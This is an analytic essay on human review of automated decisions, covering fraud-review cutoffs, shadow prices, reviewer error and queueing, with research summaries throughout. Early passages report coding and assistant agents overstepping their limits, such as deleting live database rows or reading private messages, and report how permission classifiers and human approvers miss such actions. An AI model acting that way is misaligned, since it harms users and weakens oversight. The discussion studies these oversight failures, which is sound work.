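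Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. The 97 percent figure alone is little evidence of how accurate users are, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people push back more when the question seems worth their attention, but a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having spotted any danger. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

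Many users had already opted out of at least some reviews. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Real sessions and real overreach

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use in May and June 2026. A model graded sessions on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of manual-approval sessions and 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions.

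Both figures cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, so neither is the rate of harm in ordinary use. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage will be lower even if the mode is no safer. Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when working on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they involve riskier work.

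The classifier did worse in the March tests. Anthropic collected 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorized, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them, about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate.

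Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people catch some actions that the classifier misses. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

The classifier's second check causes many of its misses. The first check alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Adding the second reduced needless blocks to 0.4 percent. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second check avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets about one more dangerous action through. That is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than roughly 780 needless blocks.

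### What 13.6 percent would do to the shop

Fraud analysts do different work from coding testers, but we can still see from the shop's figures how much the catch rate matters. The table uses the earlier cutoff formulas for a fallible reviewer. It assumes that a review costs $5 and, generously, that the reviewer never denies an honest customer (f = 0).

| Catch rate | Review band at $5 a review | Highest price worth paying for a review |
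|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01–0.90 | $45.45 |
| 89% | 0.011–0.43 | $40.45 |
| 17% | 0.059–0.097 | $7.73 |
| 13.6% | 0.074–0.093 | $6.18 |
| 5% | None | $2.27 |

At 13.6 percent, the band is so narrow that none of the shop's seven payment groups falls inside it. Reviews are worth the most at the switching point of 0.09, but even there each one saves only about $1.18. At 5 percent, the shop would do better to decide everything automatically.

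### Other people who supervise agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and about 6 percent of the actions the task required. With those error rates, the shop's band for a $5 review would run from about 0.026 to 0.17.

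This is far better than 13.6 percent, but participants spent only a couple of minutes making decisions, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may well have been happy for it to do so.

Inattention seems to be common among professionals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent did this. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since the figure was 70 percent among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43 percent among the others.

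*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earliest and latest tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. But the agents may have been writing better code by then, in which case it was sensible to approve more of it.

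People may also not realize that their checking is inadequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. A firm therefore can't estimate its reviewers' catch rate by asking them how sure they are.

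### Rare cases are easier to miss

Rarity, as well as tiredness, makes people miss a bad case among hundreds of good ones. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like, and call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

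Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening, where about 1 percent of cases were cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12 percent. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity wasn't the only difference, although one might expect people to try harder when they believe the patients are real.

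Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items doesn't consistently change. Effects were larger in smaller studies, so the published average may be too high.

If reviewers only start demanding more evidence before denying a case, they will miss more bad cases but also turn away fewer good ones, so a higher catch rate isn't always an improvement. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists reread old screening mammograms from a set in which half the women had cancer. The next table applies the error rates from both mammogram studies to the shop, where a fraud costs ten times as much as a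 wrong denial.

| Setting | Cancers caught | Healthy women wrongly flagged | Highest price the shop should pay for such a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, cancer rare | 70% | 20% | $23 |
| Evans and colleagues, half cancer | 88% | 27% | $28 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | 61% | 2% | $27 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half cancer | 81% | 33% | $22 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half cancer, with AI advice | 75% | 14% | $28 |

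In the second study, the reviewer with the higher catch rate also raised so many more false alarms that the shop should pay less for that reviewer. A hospital would weigh the errors differently, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

In the galaxy experiment, people did worse on whichever kind of picture was more common, the reverse of the prevalence effect. Feedback may explain the difference. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger prevalence effect when people learned after each case whether they were right, and they cite experiments in which people sorting items without feedback began to put too many in the rare category. The galaxy participants got no feedback. Fraud analysts usually get some, but weeks late and mostly about payments they approved, so the shop can't safely predict whether its own reviewers will come to flag too many payments or too few.

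### When the reviewer sees the software's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated answer too much. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reviewers with this bias stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the software is wrong.

AI advice reduced false alarms by more than half (last two rows of the table), but the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught only 16 that they had missed without it. One reader changed 102 assessments from suspicious to healthy after seeing the AI's output, and 32 of those women had cancer. The advice moved the radiologists toward the AI's balance between false alarms and missed cancers. The AI's threshold came from an earlier study, which chose it to match the average radiologist's false-alarm rate in ordinary screening.

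Reviewers can also trust software too little. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the AI had correctly flagged it in 13 of those. Showing the shop's analysts the software's p could therefore lead them to trust it too much or too little. Hiding p until the analyst has made a first judgment would at least let the shop measure the effect of showing it.

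### What helps reviewers, and what doesn't

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several plausible remedies that didn't reduce the effect, including forcing people to wait before answering, recording them on video and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Having two people check each case had mixed results.

Their own experiments used a task in which students looked for a letter T among Ls. Adding screens with known targets, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the other targets without increasing false alarms. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. In these experiments, though, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting gift-card frauds in the shop's queue might not help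 analysts find stolen business cards. An earlier set of experiments, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes, found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

Incentives may help too. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found more of the rare targets when those earned a larger reward than common ones. A company that pays its analysts per case rewards speed instead.

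A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an agent shows its user to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. The new display may still be worth having because each review takes less time.

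Planted cases measure the catch rate, so they are useful even if they don't improve anybody's performance. With 100 planted frauds, the shop could estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points. The shop should spread them over several months, as Evans and colleagues did, because a sudden run of frauds would change the behavior it wants to measure.

### Why the cutoffs affect the reviewer

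Because rarity affects accuracy, moving a cutoff can change the catch rate as well as the number of reviews.

Suppose the shop sends its 500 payments at p = 0.03 and its 250 at p = 0.10 to an analyst who catches half of all frauds and never denies an honest customer. After subtracting its $5 cost, each review saves $2.50 in the first group and $15 in the second, for a total of $5,000 a day.

If the shop sent only the 250 riskier payments, the share of frauds in the queue would rise from about 5 to 10 percent. The analyst could then save the same $5,000 with a third of the reviews by catching 60 percent of the frauds in the queue, or save $6,250 by catching 70 percent. But if the analyst also began denying 10 percent of honest customers, the catch rate would have to reach 69 percent to break even. Longer queues may also tire reviewers, which is why *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues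 that escalating more cases can make a system less safe.

For coding agents, the share of dangerous actions among those a reviewer sees could rise much more. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier performs as it did in March, about 1 in 6 of the actions it blocks will be dangerous. A reviewer who saw only the blocked actions would have far more reason to read each one carefully than one who saw every action.

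Yan's experiment suggests that filtering out routine actions does not always make reviewers more accurate. For one group of participants, a model approved eight routine actions and asked them about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, no better than the 59.6 percent blocked by people who saw all 18 actions. Filtering had little room to help, because overreach was already common in the full list and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. The effect could be quite different for a reviewer who sees one dangerous command in a thousand. A firm can measure this by planting test cases before and after it changes a cutoff.

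## A fixed number of reviews: ranking cases and the shadow price

At $5 a review, and with a reviewer who never errs, the online shop should review 1,960 of its 10,000 daily payments. If its staff can review only 500, the review band alone can't determine which payments to review, so the shop has to rank the ones that qualify.

### Filling 500 places

With a perfect reviewer, a review saves the expected loss from the cheaper automatic decision, min(pA, (1 − p)D), before subtracting the cost of the review. The shop should review payments in descending order of this amount.

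| Probability of fraud | Payments | Saved by one review | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | $45.00 | 250 |
| 40% | 150 | $30.00 | 150 |
| 3% | 500 | $15.00 | 100 |
| 1.5% | 1,000 | $7.50 | 0 |
| 85% | 60 | $7.50 | 0 |

These 500 reviews prevent $17,250 in losses and cost $2,500, for a net saving of $14,750 a day. With enough staff for all 1,960 reviews, the net saving would be $21,400 a day, so the shortage costs the shop $6,650 a day.

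### What one more place is worth

Instead of rationing reviews, the manager could add an internal fee to each one. With no fee, 1,960 payments are worth sending to review. A $5 fee raises the price of a review to $10 and reduces that number to 900, and a $12 fee reduces it to 400. With a $10 fee, a review costs $15, which is exactly what it saves on a payment at p = 0.03. The shop then loses nothing by sending only 100 of those payments, which fills all 500 review places.

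This fee is the shadow price. It equals the value of one more review, because the 501st review would go to another payment at p = 0.03, prevent $15 in losses and cost $5.

The algebra follows the same steps. Let sᵢ be the saving on payment i, let xᵢ be 1 if the shop reviews it and 0 if not, and let N be the number of places. The shop wants the largest possible total of xᵢ(sᵢ − c), with no more than N reviews. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a charge, λ, for each place used:

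Σ xᵢ(sᵢ − c) − λ(Σ xᵢ − N) = Σ xᵢ(sᵢ − c − λ) + λN

The last term is the same whichever payments the shop picks, so the shop can decide on each payment separately, reviewing it if sᵢ is greater than c + λ. The shop then raises λ from zero until the number of reviews falls to N, here at λ = $10.

The shop can keep its usual cutoff formulas and use $15 in them instead of $5, which narrows the review band from 0.01–0.90 to 0.03–0.70. It still has to split the tied group at p = 0.03. If it reviewed none of those payments, it would leave 100 review places empty and give up $1,000 a day. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) constructs an example in which a rule based only on the multiplier does worse than sending cases to a person at random up to the limit.

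As long as the shop has more worthwhile cases than it can review, a small change in c, the cost of a review, doesn't affect which ones it reviews. If a review cost $8 instead of $5, the same 500 payments would go to a person and the shadow price would fall from $10 to $7. So a manager who is short of staff can choose cases well with only a rough estimate of c, but needs a better one to decide whether to hire.

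### Whether to hire another reviewer

At $5 and six minutes a review, a new reviewer would cost $400 a day and handle 80 payments. All 80 would be at p = 0.03, so the hire would add 80 × $10 = $800 a day after wages.

Another 80 reviews a day would add far less than the average suggests, because the most valuable payments already have a reviewer. The existing reviews save $29.50 each after costs, and at that rate 80 more would save $2,360 a day. The $10 figure holds only for the first five new reviewers, who would finish the payments at p = 0.03. A sixth would work on payments that save only $7.50 each, adding $200 a day.

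The shadow price also changes from day to day. In the earlier fraud attack, 500 of the safest payments each became 10 percent likely to be fraudulent. All 500 review places would then go to payments at p = 0.10, leaving 250 such payments unreviewed, and one more place would be worth $40. Overtime at double the usual cost would easily pay for itself that day. When deciding on a permanent hire, the manager should use the average shadow price over many days, which would be $13 if one day in ten were like this.

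Sometimes the shop can gain more by moving shifts than by adding staff, because a reviewer who is free at 4 a.m. can't help with a payment that arrives at noon. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the simulator lets it through. With analysts spread evenly over the day, 52 percent of held transfers expired before anyone had decided them. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match when payments arrive reduced this to 2 percent. The analysts' speed and accuracy are assumed, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real bank.

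Payments also arrive one at a time, so the shop can't know the day's shadow price in advance. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) estimate it as cases arrive. Their method keeps a running count for each person or model, which rises when that person or model has received more than its planned share of cases. It then subtracts a multiple of this count from that person's or model's predicted accuracy. The shop could similarly raise its $15 cutoff when reviews run ahead of schedule and lower it when they fall behind.

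A moving cutoff isn't always better than a fixed one. In the Pix simulation with six analysts, a rule that used fixed cutoffs and automatically blocked the riskiest transfers did better than one that raised its cutoff as the queue grew. With three analysts, that advantage disappeared.

### Why the most uncertain cases can be the wrong ones

A simpler policy is to send reviewers the cases the software is least sure about, those with p closest to 0.5. If the shop could review only 200 payments, this policy would select all 150 at p = 0.40 and 50 of those at p = 0.85, preventing $4,875 in losses. Using those reviews on payments at p = 0.10 would prevent $9,000. With 500 reviews, the two policies select mostly the same payments, and the simpler one costs the shop only about $490 a day.

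Uncertainty is a worse guide to which cases to review when the stakes differ. Suppose again that a fraud costs the shop the whole payment and a wrong denial costs it a 10 percent margin. Reviewing a $30 order at p = 0.40 saves $1.80, while reviewing a $5,000 order at p = 0.02 saves $100. Ranking by uncertainty would still put the $30 order first.

Reviewer mistakes matter even more. The next table shows how much the shop saves each day compared with having no reviewers, after paying $5 a review. The second reviewer, from the earlier example, misses 20 percent of frauds and denies 5 percent of honest payments.

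| How the shop picks its 500 payments | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain first | $14,260 | −$640 |
| Largest saving, ignoring reviewer mistakes | $14,750 | $4,920 |
| Largest saving, allowing for these mistakes | $12,500 | $8,080 |

Ranking by uncertainty makes this reviewer's work a net loss, largely because it sends the reviewer the 60 payments at p = 0.85, each of which costs about $83 more to review than to deny. The best list for this reviewer has 250 payments at p = 0.10 and 250 at p = 0.03. The shadow price falls to about $4.60, and a new hire with the same error rates would add about $370 a day instead of $800.

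*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) found a milder version of this. Ranking cases by the software's uncertainty did better than having either the software or people decide every case, but ranking them by separate predictions of software and human errors did better still. Wu, Kher and Smyth prove that, when all mistakes cost the same, a reviewer with limited time should get the cases where their advantage over the software is largest, even if they are better than the software on every case.

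### Dividing cases among a team

Each reviewer on a team has a separate limit and therefore a separate shadow price. Suppose an experienced analyst and a new one each have time for one more payment. The experienced analyst has a 95 percent chance of correctly judging a gift-card order and a 94 percent chance of correctly judging a payment made with a foreign business card. The new analyst's chances are 90 percent for the gift-card order and 60 percent for the foreign card.

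If the gift-card order arrives first and goes to the experienced analyst, the new analyst gets the foreign card, and they can expect 1.55 correct decisions in total. Swapping the payments raises this to 1.84. Subtracting a shadow price of 0.10 from the experienced analyst's chance of being correct on each payment produces the swap. The new analyst gets the gift-card order because 0.90 is more than 0.85, and the experienced analyst gets the foreign card because 0.84 is more than 0.60.

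DeCCaF, the fraud-team method from Alves and colleagues, solves this problem for a batch of cases at once. It combines the classifier with a model that predicts each analyst's accuracy and an assigner that searches for the allocation with the highest expected number of correct decisions, within everyone's workload limits. The method accounts for unequal costs by giving missed frauds more weight than wrong rejections when training the classifier and the accuracy model.

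The limits are a table of numbers, with a row for each batch and a column for each analyst. If an analyst takes Tuesday off, the manager enters a zero for that day and doesn't have to retrain anything. The number of possible allocations grows very quickly with batch size, so the assigner uses a general-purpose solver with a time limit. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds.

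The bank-account test with nine simulated analysts used a public set of a million artificial applications, modeled on anonymized real ones. Across its six scenarios, the fraud-alert model flagged either 5 or 15 percent of honest applicants, and a wrong rejection cost about 1, 6 or 29 percent as much as an accepted fraud. Each scenario had 25 variations, which differed in past case assignments and workload limits.

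The main comparison method sent each application to the analyst with the highest predicted chance of being right, or to the next-best analyst if that one had no capacity left. DeCCaF did significantly better in five of the six scenarios. The result was inconclusive in the sixth, which had few alerts and the lowest penalty for wrong rejections. In that scenario, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 variations.

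The reduction in the cost of mistakes averaged 8.4 percent, but the published costs imply a range of about 1 to 19 percent across scenarios, compared with random assignment. In the two scenarios where wrong rejections had the lowest cost, the predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. DeCCaF still cut costs by about 15 percent in one of them, perhaps by choosing well which applications to leave to the classifier.

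Simulated analysts can't show whether real mistakes are predictable, since a real analyst may err because of a phone call or a bad night's sleep, and application forms record neither. Simulated analysts also don't react to changes in their work. Alves and colleagues point out that the assigner could give the hardest cases to the best analyst, which would lower that analyst's measured performance. They suggest randomly assigning some cases to every analyst, which would allow fair comparisons and provide fresh training data.

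Later work has removed some of DeCCaF's assumptions. DeCCaF estimates each analyst's errors in advance from past records, whereas the method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) keeps learning from the reviews it requests, even when the results arrive late. Wu, Kher and Smyth's method also learns during use, and one of their tests used real people's labels for noisy photographs. The method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same workloads. But it was given the right answer immediately after each decision and treated all mistakes as equally serious, neither of which is true of fraud.

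### When more reviews make each one worse

So far, a reviewer's accuracy hasn't depended on the number of cases. If it does, filling every place can be a mistake.

Suppose the shop's team has already been paid for the day and never denies an honest customer. With 250 reviews, it catches 90 percent of frauds. With 500, it has half as much time for each payment and catches 65 percent. Reviewing only the 250 payments at p = 0.10 saves $40 each, or $10,000. Adding 250 payments at p = 0.03 saves $9.75 on each of those, but the first 250 now save only $27.50 each, so the total falls to about $9,310. The shop does better by leaving half its review places empty, even though each added review looks worthwhile by itself.

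*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) gives a rule for this situation. For each possible number of reviews, w, the software calculates what a review of each case would save if the person had w cases to do. It adds up the w largest savings, then chooses the w with the highest total. The software has to recalculate the savings for each w because the order of the cases can change. For example, a review at p = 0.40 saves the shop $10 before wages with a 90 percent catch rate, but at 65 percent it costs $40 more than denying the payment.

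Kaza and colleagues tested the rule on volunteers at a simulated radar screen. Participants had two minutes to classify a set of objects as hostile or not by following a decision tree. In the first experiment, 18 people with usable results handled 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects at a time, which showed how their error rates changed with load. In the second, software with a simpler decision tree sorted batches of 30 objects and passed some to each of 14 other people. The penalty was 12 points for a missed hostile object, 8 for a false alarm and zero for passing an object to a person.

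The rule could send up to 15 objects but rarely sent more than nine. The total cost of mistakes was significantly lower than under a policy that sent seven objects chosen at random.

The comparison is better evidence for ranking than for leaving capacity unused, because it did not include a policy that ranked the objects and then sent all 15. In the researchers' simulations, ranking the cases and always sending the same number did almost as well as the full rule.

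Accuracy also fell partly because participants ran out of time. When they didn't finish, the system classified the remaining objects more or less by coin toss. A simple model in which people complete ten objects and chance decides the rest came within 0.1 of the measured rates. A firm would let the software decide unfinished cases instead, so overloading its reviewers would probably do less harm. But the first experiment excluded 10 of its 28 participants for completing too few objects, and a heavy load may have affected these people most.

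### Accuracy over a working day

The radar participants could rest between rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls with each additional case. Because each review affects the accuracy of later ones, the software has to plan the whole session, and may decide a fairly hard case itself to keep the reviewer fresh for a harder one. The method sets a maximum and a minimum workload, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier on the maximum works like a fee on reviews, while the one on the minimum works like a subsidy.

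On four collections of images, this method was more accurate than competing methods at every level of coverage. But the fatigue was simulated and severe. In one test, reviewer accuracy peaked at 80 to 100 percent and then declined toward a floor of 40 to 50 percent within a session of 200 images.

Measured declines can be smaller. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. If the shop's error-prone reviewer became 11 percentage points more likely to deny an honest customer, each review at p = 0.03 would cost about $5.30 more. That increase exceeds the $4.60 the review saves, so by late morning this reviewer should see only the payments at p = 0.10.

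The method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* uses the accuracy of the person's recent decisions and sends them fewer cases when it drops. It doesn't assume a particular pattern of fatigue. Because feedback is slow, the shop would need to plant test payments to notice a decline on the same day.

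## Review queues: waiting costs, and labels that come only from reviewed cases

A cap of 500 reviews a day treats the day's payments as one batch. In practice, payments arrive one at a time and wait until a reviewer is free, so each payment the shop sends to review delays the ones behind it. The price of a review includes the cost of that delay, which rises and falls with the number of payments already waiting.

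### How one more case delays the others

Suppose one reviewer takes 6 minutes per payment on average, payments arrive at random times, and some reviews take much longer than others. The standard formulas of queueing theory then give these waits:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review | Waiting that one more payment causes for others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
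| 80% | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 9 hours |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 38 hours |

If 4 percent of customers cancel for each hour they wait, and each cancellation costs the shop $50, an hour of waiting costs an average of $2 per customer. When reviewers are busy 90 percent of the time, sending one more payment to review adds $1.80 for its own wait and $18 for the delay it causes others. A $5 review therefore costs about $25 in total, so even with a perfect reviewer the review band shrinks from 0.01–0.90 to 0.05–0.50.

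Slower reviews have the same effect. *Queue & AI* (2026) defines the congestion cost of a reviewer's time as the number of arriving tasks, times the cost of waiting, times the rise in the average wait when each review takes slightly longer. If the reviewer who is busy 90 percent of the time spends 30 seconds more on each payment, the average wait rises from 54 minutes to more than 4 hours.

A team that shares one queue has shorter waits at the same load, but its waits also grow without limit as the load approaches capacity, and a cap on working hours can't prevent this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an institution that limits its examiners to 100 hours of review a week, which protects the examiners but not the people waiting. If 110 hours of work arrive every week, the backlog after a year is 520 hours. By Little's law, the wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which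 staff clear it, so a new case would wait more than five weeks.

### A price that depends on the number waiting

These averages are useful for planning, but software can also track how many cases are waiting at any moment. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm use that number to price deferral for a language model that can either answer a question itself or pass it to a human expert. The software should defer when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the review fee plus the expected cost of all the future waiting the case causes.

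Part of this cost has a simple formula. Let h be the cost of keeping one case waiting for one period, and μ the chance that the expert finishes a review in any period. If b cases are waiting and no more arrive, the expected cost of clearing the queue is

D(b) = h × b(b + 1) / (2μ).

Each review takes 1/μ periods on average, so the case at the front leaves after 1/μ periods, the next after 2/μ, and the last after b/μ. Adding these up and multiplying by h gives the formula.

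For the shop, a period is 3 minutes and μ is 0.5, so a review takes 6 minutes on average. If each waiting payment costs $2 an hour, h is $0.10. A payment waiting alone then costs $0.20. Adding an eleventh payment to a queue of ten raises the cost of clearing the queue by $2.20, from $11.00 to $13.20. The next table adds this cost to the $5 fee and again assumes a perfect reviewer.

| Place in the queue | Added waiting cost | Price of the review | Review band |
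|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0.20 | $5.20 | 0.010–0.90 |
| 11th | $2.20 | $7.20 | 0.014–0.86 |
| 50th | $10.00 | $15.00 | 0.03–0.70 |
| 100th | $20.00 | $25.00 | 0.05–0.50 |
| 200th | $40.00 | $45.00 | 0.09–0.10 |

Reviewing a payment at p = 0.015 is worth $7.50, so the shop should send it to a person when 11 other payments are waiting but not when 12 are.

These prices are minimums, because the clearing formula assumes that no more payments join the queue. Any that do join will also wait longer. Saketos and colleagues calculate the full marginal cost by working backwards from the last period, and prove that it never falls as the queue grows. So for each level of confidence, there is a queue length at which the software should stop sending payments for review.

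They tested the rule on 50,000 artificial queries, with a wrong answer costing 2, a review costing 0.25 and μ at 0.5. With a waiting cost of 0.005 per period, the software sent about 50 percent of queries to the expert, which was nearly all the expert could handle. With a waiting cost of 0.5, it sent 23 percent, and accuracy fell from 91 to 81 percent.

Another test used medical exam questions, an expert who finished a review in only one period out of five, and a queue with room for eight. Two methods that ignored the queue kept it full 41 to 56 percent of the time. With a wrong answer costing 1, their total costs over 50,000 questions exceeded those of the best possible policy by about 8,600 and 10,100, equivalent to one extra mistake every five or six questions. The best method that took account of the queue had an excess cost of only 36. A method that trusted the language model's stated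 confidence and set a fixed limit on queue length had an excess cost of 1,231, so even this crude response to congestion avoided most of the excess. When the expert could answer immediately, taking account of the queue made no difference.

All these tests assume an expert who is always right, costs that the software knows, and a language model whose accuracy stays the same. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) drop the last assumption and let the software switch between more and less reliable periods. They prove that the cutoff for review should rise with the backlog but fall when the software becomes less reliable. A fraud attack pushes the cutoff in both directions, because it fills the queue and makes p less accurate. Retraining the model can take weeks, so for a while the shop would have to accept a longer queue to catch more of the software's errors.

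Wang and Rachev also find a limit beyond which no policy can meet a given safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. If the standard requires 600 reviews a day and the staff can do 500, the backlog grows by 100 a day whatever the cutoff, so the shop has to hire more reviewers or lower the standard.

### Posts that stay up while they wait

Delay does a different kind of harm on a social media platform, where a post is either visible or hidden while it waits for a moderator. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this case. The software immediately keeps or removes each post and decides whether to queue it for a reviewer, who later reverses the decision if it was wrong. Until then, a harmful post does more damage the longer it stays up, and a wrongly removed post loses more of its audience.

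They use a simple example to show how a fixed cutoff fails. One post arrives every minute, and the reviewers can check one every two minutes. All posts look the same to the software, so any fixed cutoff on its estimate sends either all of them to review or none. If it sends none, the software's decision stands for every post. If it sends all, the queue grows until most posts have lost their audience before a reviewer sees them, and the total loss is still at least two-thirds of what it would be without reviewers. Reviewing every other post immediately would cut the loss in half.

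Real cutoffs are more flexible than this, but arrivals and staffing also vary more. A fixed cutoff will overload the reviewers during an election or leave them idle on a quiet morning.

Their alternative, BACID, estimates the loss if nobody reviews a post, which is the expected harm per minute from the software's decision multiplied by the number of minutes the post will attract views. It then multiplies this loss by 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of post types and ℓ is the longest time that any post attracts views. If the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting, BACID sends the post to review.

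In an example with four types of post, every post attracts views for 10,000 minutes, or about a week, and the constant is 1/200. If leaving a post of one type to the software loses 0.4 units a minute, the expected loss is 4,000, so BACID sends posts of that type to review as long as no more than 20 (4,000/200) are waiting. If the loss is 0.04 units a minute, the limit is 2. When a reviewer becomes free, BACID picks the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type, and takes its oldest post.

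Saketos and colleagues' marginal cost depends on how often cases arrive and how fast experts work, so the software needs known or estimated values for both. BACID needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. Its queue length serves the same purpose as the shadow price under a daily cap, because a long queue indicates that review time is scarce.

Lykouris and Weng prove that BACID's average excess loss grows at most with the square root of the time posts attract views, while the loss under a fixed cutoff can grow in direct proportion to that time. If posts attracted views for 100 times as long, the worst-case excess would be about 10 times as large under BACID and 100 times as large under a fixed cutoff. They also prove that no fixed, non-random policy can avoid square-root growth.

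In their simulation, nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods and then only two for the next 1,000, in a cycle that repeated 100 times. BACID's excess loss stayed close to zero, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers in each period and adjusted its choices to match, but it still did worse because random runs of arrivals can fill a queue even when the average load is manageable. As in the KTH tests, the reviewers never made mistakes, and the software was given the average harm of each type of post.

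### How Facebook planned its queues

By 2021, Facebook was managing its review queues with a simulator. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how it replays past posts, reviewers' schedules and skills, and the growth in each post's views. Facebook couldn't rely on standard queueing formulas because arrivals and staffing changed constantly and a post's severity was unknown until someone reviewed it. Ordinary experiments were also difficult because reviewers worked on several queues, so a change to one affected the others.

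In one example, moving a queue of posts to reviewers in Texas raises their workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewer time in use | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Average time from arrival to decision | 189 seconds | 1,343 seconds |

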